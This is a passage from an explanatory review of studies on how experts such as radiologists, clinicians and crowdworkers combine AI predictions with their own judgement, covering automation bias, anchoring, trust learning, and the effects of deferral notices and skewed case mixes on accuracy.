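In the simplest case, evidence(model) is the model's log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. The benchmark has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d and automation neglect when b is smaller. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a similar equation with a third weight, on prior beliefs. They define anchoring bias as a weight above 1 on the model's output, with less weight on everything else. The two definitions can disagree, since an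 expert with b = 0.8 and d = 0.5 has automation bias under Agarwal's definition but no anchoring bias under Rastogi's.

For the scan with her 70%, the model's 20% and a base rate of one half, different weights give these results:

| How she combines them | Weight on model, b | Weight on own view, d | Probability of pneumonia | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 | 37% | No pneumonia |
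| Anchoring on the model | 2 | 1 | 13% | No pneumonia |
| Under-response to the model | 0.5 | 1 | 54% | Pneumonia |
| Overconfidence in herself | 1 | 2 | 58% | Pneumonia |

Anchoring changes her stated probability here but not her answer, so it doesn't affect her accuracy on this scan. Under-response and overconfidence lead to the same answer for different reasons. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Alex Moehring, reports that overconfidence explained most of the shortfall among fact-checkers, while radiologists' shortfall came almost entirely from neglecting the AI.

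Experts can also make a mistake that the weights don't cover, which is to treat the model's prediction as new information when it rests on things they have already seen. Suppose pneumonia is present on 10% of scans, and a radiologist who has noticed a faint opacity puts the probability at 30%. The model displays 40%. Taken by itself, that score multiplies the base-rate odds of pneumonia by six. But the model has probably reacted to the same opacity. If scans with such an opacity usually score higher than 40% when the patient does have pneumonia, the score is mild evidence against it. If the score should halve the odds, the correct estimate is about 18%, but a radiologist who treats it as independent of what she saw arrives at 72%. Even if she gives it only a quarter of the full weight, her estimate rises to about 40% when it should have fallen.

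Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for ignoring the overlap between one's own information and the model's. They prove that advice never worsens the decisions of someone whose only fault is to underweight the model, with d = 1, but it can do so for someone who overweights the model or ignores the overlap.

### Chest X-rays with a displayed probability

Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas on 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that estimates the probability of each condition. Every radiologist saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists reported a probability for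 each condition and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The study compared their answers with those of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai, counting a condition as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%.

The experiment used three designs because each had a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Only the second and third designs show how the same radiologist's judgement of the same scan changes.

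The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between their reports and those probabilities by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI never received, brought their reports 4.0% closer to the standard.

The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who had been uncertain on their own, but worsened their performance when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

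Agarwal and colleagues fitted the weighted equation to the repeated readings. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and assumed that radiologists treat the AI's probability as independent of what they have seen themselves. For the scan that the radiologist put at 70% and the model at 20%, those weights give about 60%, so she would keep her diagnosis, whereas under the benchmark she would change it. Versions that allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse. They also failed to reproduce a pattern in the data. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a Bayesian would have lowered them. The X-ray with the faint opacity shows how that can happen.

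This is the strongest evidence here about experts at their own job, and it counts against showing predictions on deferred cases, since a deferral policy tends to give experts the cases where the model is unsure. But the radiologists saw the AI's output on every case, so we can't tell from this result how they would have read only deferred cases. Accuracy here means agreement with the Mount Sinai panel, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, though the treatment effects hold under several other ways of building that standard. The fitted weights deserve more caution, because the researchers did not register that analysis in advance and the weights varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI.

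### Whether advice is used, and how much

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, split the response to advice into two stages. People first decide whether to use the advice at all (activation) and, if they do, how much to change their own judgement (integration).

In their experiments, participants first answered a two-way question on a slider running from "definitely A" to "definitely B". They then saw the advice, marked on the same scale, and answered again. The researchers counted a person as activated if the slider moved by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the bar. They measured the size of the move by the weight of advice:

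weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

On a slider from 0 to 1, a person who starts at 0.4, sees advice at 0.8 and moves to 0.6 has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person moved past the advice, which is not necessarily a mistake. If two independent judges give 70% and 80% and the base rate is 50%, adding their log-odds gives 90%, which is a weight of about 2 for the judge who started at 70%.

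The study recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers. The main experiments covered four tasks of 32 questions each: dating paintings, recognising American cities, spotting sarcasm, and guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000. The advice given to all participants was the averaged answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts. Half thought it came from an AI and half thought it came from people, so any difference between the groups comes from the label.

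| Task | Accuracy before advice | Gain, "human" advice | Gain, "AI" advice | Activated, "human" advice | Activated, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 65.7% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 72.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | 73.1% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Census | 70.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | 41.8% | 47.5% |

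Vodrahalli and colleagues found that labelling advice as "AI" changed how often people used it. Participants used "AI" advice less only on the sarcasm task, which was also the only one where they thought people would do better than an AI. Among those who changed their answers, the two label groups did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave the advice.

In a regression across the four tasks, confidence also affected the odds of activation. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in the first answer lowered the odds by about 44%, while the same increase in the advice's confidence raised them by about 24%. A one-standard-deviation stronger belief that the source was the better one for the task raised the odds by about 28%, but had no detectable effect on how far the answer moved.

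Activation is not the adoption rate used in the formula for assisted accuracy. It includes people who became surer of an answer that the advice supported, and people who moved towards contradicting advice without changing their answer. To get from one to the other, take someone whose first answer x is below the midpoint and who sees advice A above it. With a weight w, she changes her answer only if

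w > (0.5 − x) / (A − x)

An expert who starts at 0.4 and sees advice of 0.8 must give the advice a weight above 0.25 to cross the midpoint. If she starts at 0.1, the weight must be above 0.57. Except for people who start almost at the midpoint, the adoption rate is the share of people contradicted by the advice who are activated, multiplied by the share of those activated people whose move crosses the midpoint. Confidence can reduce both shares, which is a good reason to expect adoption rates to vary by kind of case.

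The gains also suggest that people were selective about which advice they adopted. Participants shown "AI" advice reached about 77.5% accuracy on paintings and 74.0% on the census task, slightly above the advice's expected accuracy of 76.6% and 73.4%. If they had adopted correct and wrong advice at equal rates, they would have scored below it. The margins are small, and these participants saw the advice's confidence level, which may have helped them identify wrong advice.

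In a smaller experiment with a real model and real experts, 37 dermatologists judged from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice that was right in 83.3% of cases. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0% when the advice was labelled as AI and from 67.9% to 74.2% when it was labelled as human, and just under 30% of answers changed in each group. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the advice, but among those who used it, experience had no significant effect on how much they changed their answers. A policy that chooses between dermatologists by their unaided accuracy would not account for this difference in how likely they are to use advice.

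All these participants gave an answer before seeing any advice. A radiologist who opens a deferred scan with the prediction beside it may never form a separate opinion, so the two-stage model explains little about how she reaches her decision.

### An expert's internal rule

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe an expert with her own deferral rule. She sees the case and a message from the AI, which may include its prediction and an explanation. Her rule then determines whether she gives the AI's answer or her own. Even when she gives her own answer, the message may have influenced it.

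The rule starts with a default that the expert uses before she has learned anything specific about the AI. One simple default is to follow the AI whenever her own chance of error is at least some threshold. One threshold suggested in the paper is the AI's error rate. With that threshold, the default matches the Bayesian rule for contradictions, provided she knows both error rates.

The expert then learns local exceptions to her default from experience. She remembers whether following the AI would have been the better choice in each past case, and how similar a new case must be for that lesson to apply. For each new case, she takes a vote among the remembered cases that are similar enough, giving more weight to the more similar ones. If there are none, she uses the default. Suppose a hazy scan reminds a radiologist of three earlier ones. Following the AI would have been the better choice for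 the closest, which has a similarity of 0.9, but not for the other two, at 0.6 and 0.5. The vote is 0.9 for following the AI and 1.1 against, so she keeps her own diagnosis.

Under this model, the adoption rates are the shares of contradicted cases on which the rule returns 1, counted separately for correct and wrong advice. They vary with the kind of case because her lessons are local, and they change as she gains experience. If the system shows her predictions only on deferred scans, that experience comes from the cases where the AI model is weakest. This may serve her well on those cases, but it is a poor basis for judging the AI model if the department later displays every prediction.

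The paper assumes that the expert's own skill stays fixed and that only the rule changes. To test whether people can learn a better rule, the researchers taught crowdworkers using selected examples from a question-answering task. Only about half of the crowdworkers they taught worked out correctly where the AI went wrong, and those who did performed better. An expert who drew the wrong lesson from the same examples would adopt the AI's advice at different rates, and her unaided answers would not show this.

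### Learning what a confidence score is worth

When the screen also shows the model's confidence, the expert has to work out what that number means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how quickly people do this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 online participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

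The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. Its confidence scores were a reasonable guide in the standard version, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth they were reversed, so higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard scores, from 55% to 87% with overconfident ones and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones. With reversed scores it rose only from 42% to 69%. In that group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last twenty rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

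Li and Steyvers model what a participant believes about the AI as a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(believed accuracy) = t + s · log-odds(displayed confidence)

Here t is baseline trust and s is sensitivity to the displayed confidence. After every round, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) minus the believed accuracy. The change in s is also multiplied by the log-odds of the displayed confidence, so for the same error, s changes more when the confidence is extreme than when it is near 50%.

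On average, participants began with baseline trust t = 0.60 and sensitivity s = 0.69, so when the AI displayed 90% confidence, they believed it was right about 89% of the time. If the AI is wrong on such a prediction, the learning rates estimated for the overconfident version (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity) lower t to 0.19 and s to 0.59. The next time the AI displays 90%, the participant believes it is right about 82% of the time. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9, so participants took a displayed 50% to mean about 13%, down from 65% at the start.

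So experts may adopt advice at quite different rates in their first week and a month later, even though the model hasn't changed. It is uncertain how far this applies in a clinic, because these participants had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's and learned the right answer within moments. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or may never find out.

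### Effort when an answer is already on screen

An expert may also look less carefully once she has seen a prediction. This differs from giving the prediction too much weight, because it weakens her own evidence before she combines the two. But when there are only two possible diagnoses, a radiologist who misses a shadow because the model found nothing gives the same answer as one who sees the shadow and dismisses it for the same reason. A comparison of unaided and assisted answers would count both as adopting wrong advice.

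The experiments here don't measure lost effort directly. In the radiology study, radiologists took about 4% longer per reading with the AI, so they weren't rushing through the cases where it made them worse, though time is only a rough measure of attention.

Rastogi and colleagues instead varied how much time people had. They started from the idea that people adjust away from a first answer only until they reach something plausible, because adjusting takes effort. In their experiment, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a course. After 15 practice cases, the workers judged 36 new ones with the AI's prediction displayed, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one. The workers disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had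 25, a trend that was barely statistically significant.

If the effect is real, how often radiologists adopt wrong advice depends on their workload. A policy that defers more scans to the same radiologist could then lead her to adopt wrong advice more often, because she would have less time for each scan.

### The dispute over the word "anchoring"

Rastogi and colleagues regard their results as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to the label. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration of anchoring, people saw a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25% and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, though they had no reason to think the wheel contained any information about Africa. A model's prediction usually does contain information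 about the case, so moving towards it is not in itself a mistake.

The participants in this experiment had particularly good reason to follow the AI. The researchers told them it was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was. On the test cases, including the swapped ones, it was right only 58.3% of the time. By the benchmark, someone who believes the 85% figure should override the AI only when she is more than 85% sure of her own answer. Collins argues that people are not biased when they act on what they have been told, even if it turns out to be false.

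The weighted equation shows why agreement with the AI isn't enough to tell whether a person is anchored on its advice. Someone who believes that the AI is 85% accurate and gives its advice its proper weight will override it only when she is more than 85% sure. Someone who believes that it is 70% accurate but gives its advice about twice its proper weight will do the same, although only she is anchored. The effect of extra time doesn't distinguish the two either, because 15 more seconds could help someone adjust away from an anchor or let her find more evidence of her own.

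Rastogi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 479 participants and an AI that lacked three useful facts about each student. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, participants working without the AI were right 61.8% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's predictions and had the same 25 seconds for these cases were right only 37.5% of the time, so the wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by about 39%. Accuracy on these cases rose to 43.8% in another group that had the same amount of time and was also told that the AI's confidence was low.

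Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 61.9% without the AI to between 61.0% and 61.9% in the four groups that saw its advice. The AI alone scored 60%. The gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out. These averages match what the formula for assisted accuracy predicts for people who adopt correct and wrong advice at the same rate and are about as accurate unaided as the AI.

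Collins adds that the more common problem is too little reliance, with people tending to override a better model too often. The radiologists' weight of 0.26 on the AI is consistent with this, but they also treated its score as independent evidence, which led them to follow it in the wrong direction on uncertain cases. Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken picture of the AI.

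To fit a deferral policy, we need to measure how often the expert adopts correct and incorrect advice on each kind of case, under the conditions in which she will work, but we don't need to know why she adopts it. Suppose one expert believes a claim that the model is 85% accurate, while another believes it is 70% accurate but gives its advice double weight. If they have the same assisted accuracy, the same policy suits both. The reason matters when the department changes something. If it announces that the model is really 70% accurate, the first expert will start overriding it more often and her assisted accuracy will need measuring again, while the second already believed that figure and has no reason to change.

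## What happens to accuracy when deferred cases carry a prediction or a notice

Most participants in the experiments above saw the model's output on every case. A deferral system instead gives the expert only the cases where the model seems weak, and it may show a prediction, a deferral notice, both or neither. Two experiments come close to these conditions. In one, paid online participants looked for animals in photographs that a model had deferred. In the other, hospital clinicians decided how to treat patients after an AI withheld some of its predictions.

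### Wrong predictions on hard cases

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label images from motion-triggered cameras. Bondi and colleagues' policy deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. For the experiment they picked 80 of these, divided equally between animals the model had detected, animals it had missed, empty scenes it had labelled correctly and empty scenes it had labelled as containing an animal. The model was right on half of them. Each of the 198 participants labelled all 80 images, 20 under each display.

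| What participants saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues report the figures for no message and for the notice alone. The other two can be calculated from their averages for all images with a notice (60.4%) and all images with a prediction (57.8%).

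The prediction alone lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 points on images the model had wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on images the model had right. These changes gave the net adoption rates calculated earlier, about 17% for wrong advice and 15% for correct advice. Bondi and colleagues do not calculate these rates, which depend on the baseline. They also measured, image by image, how often participants who saw no message agreed with the model. Agreement was 69.6% where the model was right and 44.9% where it was wrong. On that baseline, correct advice could have changed 30.4% of answers and wrong advice 55.1%, and the net adoption rates become 17% for correct advice and 16% for wrong advice. Because changing the baseline reverses which rate is higher, the difference between them is too small to interpret.

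The near-equal adoption rates fit one of Bondi and colleagues' explanations for the loss, that there were more answers for wrong predictions to change. The rates do not support their other suggestion, that participants took in wrong predictions more than correct ones, which would be a bias towards bad advice.

The size of the overall loss also depends on how the researchers chose the images. The model was right on 50% of the images they chose, but on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At 57.7%, the same gains and losses would lower participants' accuracy by 0.7 points instead of 1.8. If the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred images, showing its predictions would improve accuracy.

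The model had been right on nine of the ten practice images, so participants had some reason to trust it. They still used its predictions sparingly, mostly when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points among low-confidence answers and by 4.5 points among high-confidence ones.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a similar loss among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each has its own standard treatment. The AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100, and the system could withhold one of these predictions while showing the others. Because the clinicians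 made every treatment decision, withholding a prediction was not deferral in the strict sense.

Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction for the remaining six patients. For the other 134 clinicians, the system replaced any prediction in a set of 28 with the message "the model defers to you". Nearly all of those 28, out of 135 predictions in total, were wrong. The results below cover only this set. A false positive is a treatment for a condition the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a missing treatment for a condition the patient has.

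| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy (95% interval) | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| False positive rate | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| False negative rate | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. The intervals overlap, but the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test that accounts for which clinician and patient each answer came from. Clinicians alone were right 62% of the time, so the predictions cost them about 19% of the answers they would have got right. This is close to the 17% for the wildlife participants, although the tasks and people had little in common. The 19% is approximate because about a tenth of the 28 predictions were correct.

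By the same arithmetic, the net adoption rate was about 25% when the AI wrongly reported a condition and about 14% when it wrongly ruled one out. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a single adoption rate for wrong advice would hide it.

### A notice in place of the prediction

In the wildlife experiment, showing participants a deferral notice instead of nothing raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but this is a guess because they recorded no response times. The policy also defers so few cases that the same gain across all 1,297 deferred images would correct only about 45 answers out of 150,000.

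The notice also changed how participants used a prediction. On images the model got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the notice brought this back to about 50%. Participants seem to have discounted correct predictions too, since the averages imply that their accuracy on images the model got right was roughly 67% with the notice, compared with 71% with the prediction alone. A notice can therefore make people less likely to follow both correct and wrong advice, which moves their accuracy back towards its level with neither a prediction nor a notice.

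Replacing a wrong prediction with the notice recovered 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy that the clinicians had lost. False positives returned to about their unaided level (41% against 40%), but false negatives stayed at 42%, which was 11 points above the unaided rate and about the same as when the wrong predictions were displayed. Jabbour and colleagues found that the increase over the unaided rate was statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the notice were leaving out treatments that they would have given without any AI.

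The remaining gap in accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that accuracy had fully recovered, because the researchers planned the sample to detect a 10-point drop and could easily have missed a real gap of 7 points. Their main tests also compared each AI condition only with the unaided baseline, so they did not test whether the 5-point improvement from withholding was significant.

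Another weakness is that every clinician treated the unaided patients first, so fatigue or practice could account for part of any difference from the baseline. These effects can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because both worked in the same order. The accuracy and error rates also come from separate statistical models and don't match exactly. With false positives at 41% and false negatives at 42%, accuracy should be between 58% and 59%, not 55%.

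More important for a deferral system, the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and, to imitate an imperfect system, enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. A real policy has to rely on estimates of where the model will fail. In the wildlife project, the model was right on more than half of the images its policy deferred. A hospital that withheld predictions based on such estimates would also hide a lot of useful advice, so the benefit would probably be smaller than 5 points.

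The split between the two kinds of error affects routing whenever one kind does more harm than the other. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients. Suppose half the patients have a condition, an unnecessary treatment counts as one unit of harm and a missed treatment as three. The expected harm per decision is 0.5 × 0.31 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 0.67, at the unaided error rates and about 0.84 at the rates with the notice. A policy fitted on unaided answers would defer any case where the model's expected harm exceeds 0.67. With the notice displayed, deferring reduces expected harm only when the model's exceeds 0.84, so the policy would wrongly defer every case in between.

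### Why the notice helped in one experiment and not the other

The two experiments compare the notice with different baselines. Nobody told the wildlife participants that the model had deferred all 80 images. They saw notices on only half, so an image without a notice could seem like an easy one for the model. They may have examined these images less carefully than someone who had never heard of the model would. If so, 58.4% understates their unaided accuracy. The clinicians treated their first three patients before the researchers introduced the AI, which gives a cleaner baseline, except that the order was fixed.

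Bondi and colleagues therefore compared announced deferral with silent deferral, while Jabbour and colleagues compared it with no AI at all. Both results could hold in the same hospital. For example, clinicians there might be right 62% of the time without AI, 52% when the system silently hides a prediction and 55% when it adds a notice. The notice would then improve accuracy over silent deferral but still leave it below the clinicians' unaided level.

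The clinicians' errors moved in one direction, which the baselines don't explain. A more likely reason is that their task has a default. A clinician who is unsure about heart failure can leave out the diuretic, whereas someone unsure about a photograph must choose between "animal" and "no animal", and neither amounts to doing nothing. The system also withheld only some of the predictions for each patient, so a clinician might see a high score for pneumonia next to a notice for heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, or that clinicians read a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis.

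Misunderstanding is a less likely cause, because clinicians in the notice group had to select a statement before continuing that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. But someone can understand that statement and still lean towards the conditions the AI has scored.

The wildlife data might contain a similar shift that isn't visible in overall accuracy. Half of the images contained animals, so accuracy would have stayed the same if the notice had made participants miss animals in five more of every hundred images that contained them and report animals in five fewer of every hundred empty scenes. Bondi and colleagues compare accuracy across the displays but don't compare missed animals or false alarms.

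People in both experiments may have taken the notice as a sign of difficulty. The clinicians' average difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with the notices. Extra effort can help when the answer is visible in the picture, as with a distant animal on the horizon. It may help less when the patient's record is ambiguous, and a clinician who expects a hard case may become more hesitant to treat, though neither experiment tested these explanations.

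Familiarity with such tools may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, the false negative rate was 13 points higher with the notice than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher, and their accuracy recovered fully. If experience is the cause, the effect could fade as a department gets used to the system. But the experienced group was also older and had a higher share of men and physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups. Bondi and colleagues also gave their wildlife survey to two people who work with the Serengeti images professionally. The notice improved accuracy for both, though they responded somewhat differently to the other displays. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their particular results will carry over to other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

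### How withheld advice affects later advice

Withholding a prediction on one case can also change how people use the predictions they see afterwards. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight personal-finance questions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each question had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

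The analysis covers 455 online participants. In the abstention group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen questions from questions 3 to 6, and participants saw "No advice available." The comparison group received advice on every question. On the last two questions, both groups received advice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 participants with the highest self-rated financial skill, acceptance was 38.2% in the comparison group and 53.3% in the abstention group. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so a policy couldn't predict their responses from accuracy records.

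Many people in this experiment switched from one good option to the other, so acceptance differs from the adoption rate in the formula for assisted accuracy. The average accuracies before and after advice on the last two questions give a closer estimate of the adoption rate. Self-rated experts corrected about 37% of their wrong first answers in the comparison group and 55% in the abstention group. The other participants corrected about 74% and 62%. Withholding some advice therefore seems to have raised the experts' adoption of correct advice and lowered everyone else's.

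For the experts, withholding answers mainly prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their own first answer was wrong. Before the first withheld answer (or its equivalent in the comparison group), this rate was similar in both groups, at 61% in the abstention group and 57% in the comparison group. Afterwards it was 67% and 41%, respectively. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view, and experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort. Two of the same researchers had earlier proposed a penalty for each piece of contradicting advice, and the effort ratings give that idea some support. But in the study's statistical model, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

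A competing explanation is that the experts may have tired of being contradicted rather than of receiving advice. On the two questions where the abstention group got no advice, the comparison group was advised to choose the other good option, even if their first choice was already good. The AI therefore contradicted people in the comparison group about three times during the first six questions, and people in the abstention group about once. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who were contradicted more often accepted less advice later, but that check relied on only 55 people.

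The experiment did not measure how often experts adopt wrong advice, because the AI never gave any. If selective advice made the experts better at recognising good recommendations, it would raise their assisted accuracy. If it only made them more willing to agree, they would also adopt more wrong advice, and their accuracy could fall on cases where the model is weak. The experiment also provides little evidence about how a notice affects a person's own judgement, since participants chose an answer before learning whether they would get advice.

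Withholding correct advice also reduced accuracy immediately. On questions 3 to 6, participants in the abstention group gave a good final answer 83% of the time, compared with 91% in the comparison group. A system in real use would try to withhold incorrect advice, so its losses should be smaller.

The optimal rule in learning to defer assumes that the expert's accuracy on a case depends only on that case. These results suggest that her accuracy when she sees a prediction also depends on how often the system hid its predictions on other cases. Changing the threshold for hiding advice on faint lesions could therefore affect how she uses advice on hazy scans.

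### The mix of deferred cases

Even a system that shows no prediction determines which cases the expert sees together. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of the Same* that this alone can change the expert's accuracy. A model tends to be less sure about a category with few training examples, so a deferral policy sends the expert disproportionately many cases from that category.

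They tested three established deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training scans showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the policies deferred about 10% of all scans, these included between 38% and 48% of the scans with a pneumothorax. If the test scans had the same 3.21% rate, about 12% to 16% of the scans deferred to a radiologist would show a pneumothorax, roughly four to five times the share among all scans.

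A change of that size can alter the correct answer. Suppose a scan has features that are ten times as likely with a collapsed lung as without one. The probability that this patient has the condition is about 25% on a list where 3.21% of patients have it, and about 62% on a list where 14% do. A radiologist who still assumes the ordinary caseload would miss cases that she would catch if she knew how the policy had selected them.

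To see how people respond to a skewed list, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They told everyone that a model had deferred all 150, and displayed no predictions. One group saw equal numbers of each type. For each of the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one type. Two of the three policies produced a similarly extreme mix when the researchers removed most of one type of galaxy from the training data. Every group's images came from the same two pools, so no group had harder images than another.

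| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | about 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the reported averages and odds ratios. In both unbalanced groups, participants did worst on the type they saw most. A standard test found no overall difference between the groups because it gives the two types equal weight, and the gain on the rare type roughly offset the loss on the common one. In use, most cases are of the common type, so total accuracy falls by about 10 points.

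Part of that fall would happen even if people judged the images the same way, because one type is slightly harder than the other. A forecast can allow for this by applying the balanced group's accuracy on each type to the new mix, which gives about 73% for the mostly smooth list and 77% for the mostly non-smooth one. Participants scored 65% and 66%, so the forecast would be 8 to 11 points too high. If the model alone were right on 70% of the galaxies in either list, a policy using that forecast would defer those galaxies to people even though the model would have been more accurate.

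The participants' answers were much more evenly split than the images. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called about 57% smooth, and when 10% were, they called about 40% smooth. Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who distrust a run of identical answers on a multiple-choice test and change one to break the pattern. In the unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced one, the longer participants had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the loss of accuracy.

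Other research has found that airport screeners and radiologists looking for cancer tend to miss targets they seldom see, whereas these participants did better on the rarer type. The difference may come from what people expect. Screeners know that weapons are rare, but the galaxy participants had no information about how common each type was and received no feedback, and their accuracy didn't change over the 150 images. This makes it hard to predict which way a radiologist's errors would shift, because she knows how common a collapsed lung is in her ordinary work but not among the cases a new policy selects.

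Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling experts that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. A department could also rebalance the list by adding cases the model would otherwise have handled, but this could lose more correct answers than it gains. In the mostly smooth group, adding 120 non-smooth galaxies would yield about 12 more correct answers on the original 150 images. If the model is right on 90% of the added galaxies and people on 78%, giving those galaxies to people would lose about 14.

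### Whether hiding the prediction restores unaided accuracy

Hiding a prediction removes the errors it would have caused, but it doesn't reliably return experts to their unaided accuracy. When the AI withheld its wrong predictions, the clinicians' false positives returned to their unaided level, but their false negatives stayed 11 points higher than without AI. The galaxy participants never saw a prediction, yet with a skewed list of cases their accuracy fell well short of a forecast based on balanced cases. In the wildlife experiment, participants were more accurate with the notice than without it, so a policy that ignored the notice would underestimate them.

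How much this matters for routing depends on the gap between the expert's accuracy and the model's. In the clinicians' experiment, the AI was right on about 10% of the predictions it withheld, so the clinicians were the better choice whether their accuracy was 62% or 55%. Using unaided accuracy there would make the forecast too optimistic, but it wouldn't misroute those decisions.

People's margin over the model was much smaller in the wildlife project. When the participants' results are weighted to match the model's 57.7% accuracy on deferred images, their accuracy is about 59.6% with nothing on the screen, 58.9% with the prediction and 63.1% with the notice alone. The last figure assumes that the notice helps equally on all images. The participants' advantage over the model is therefore about 2, 1 and 5 points, respectively. If deferral had to add 3 points of accuracy per image to justify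 a person's time, it would be worthwhile only with the notice shown and the prediction hidden.

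## Estimating assisted accuracy directly from the AI's score

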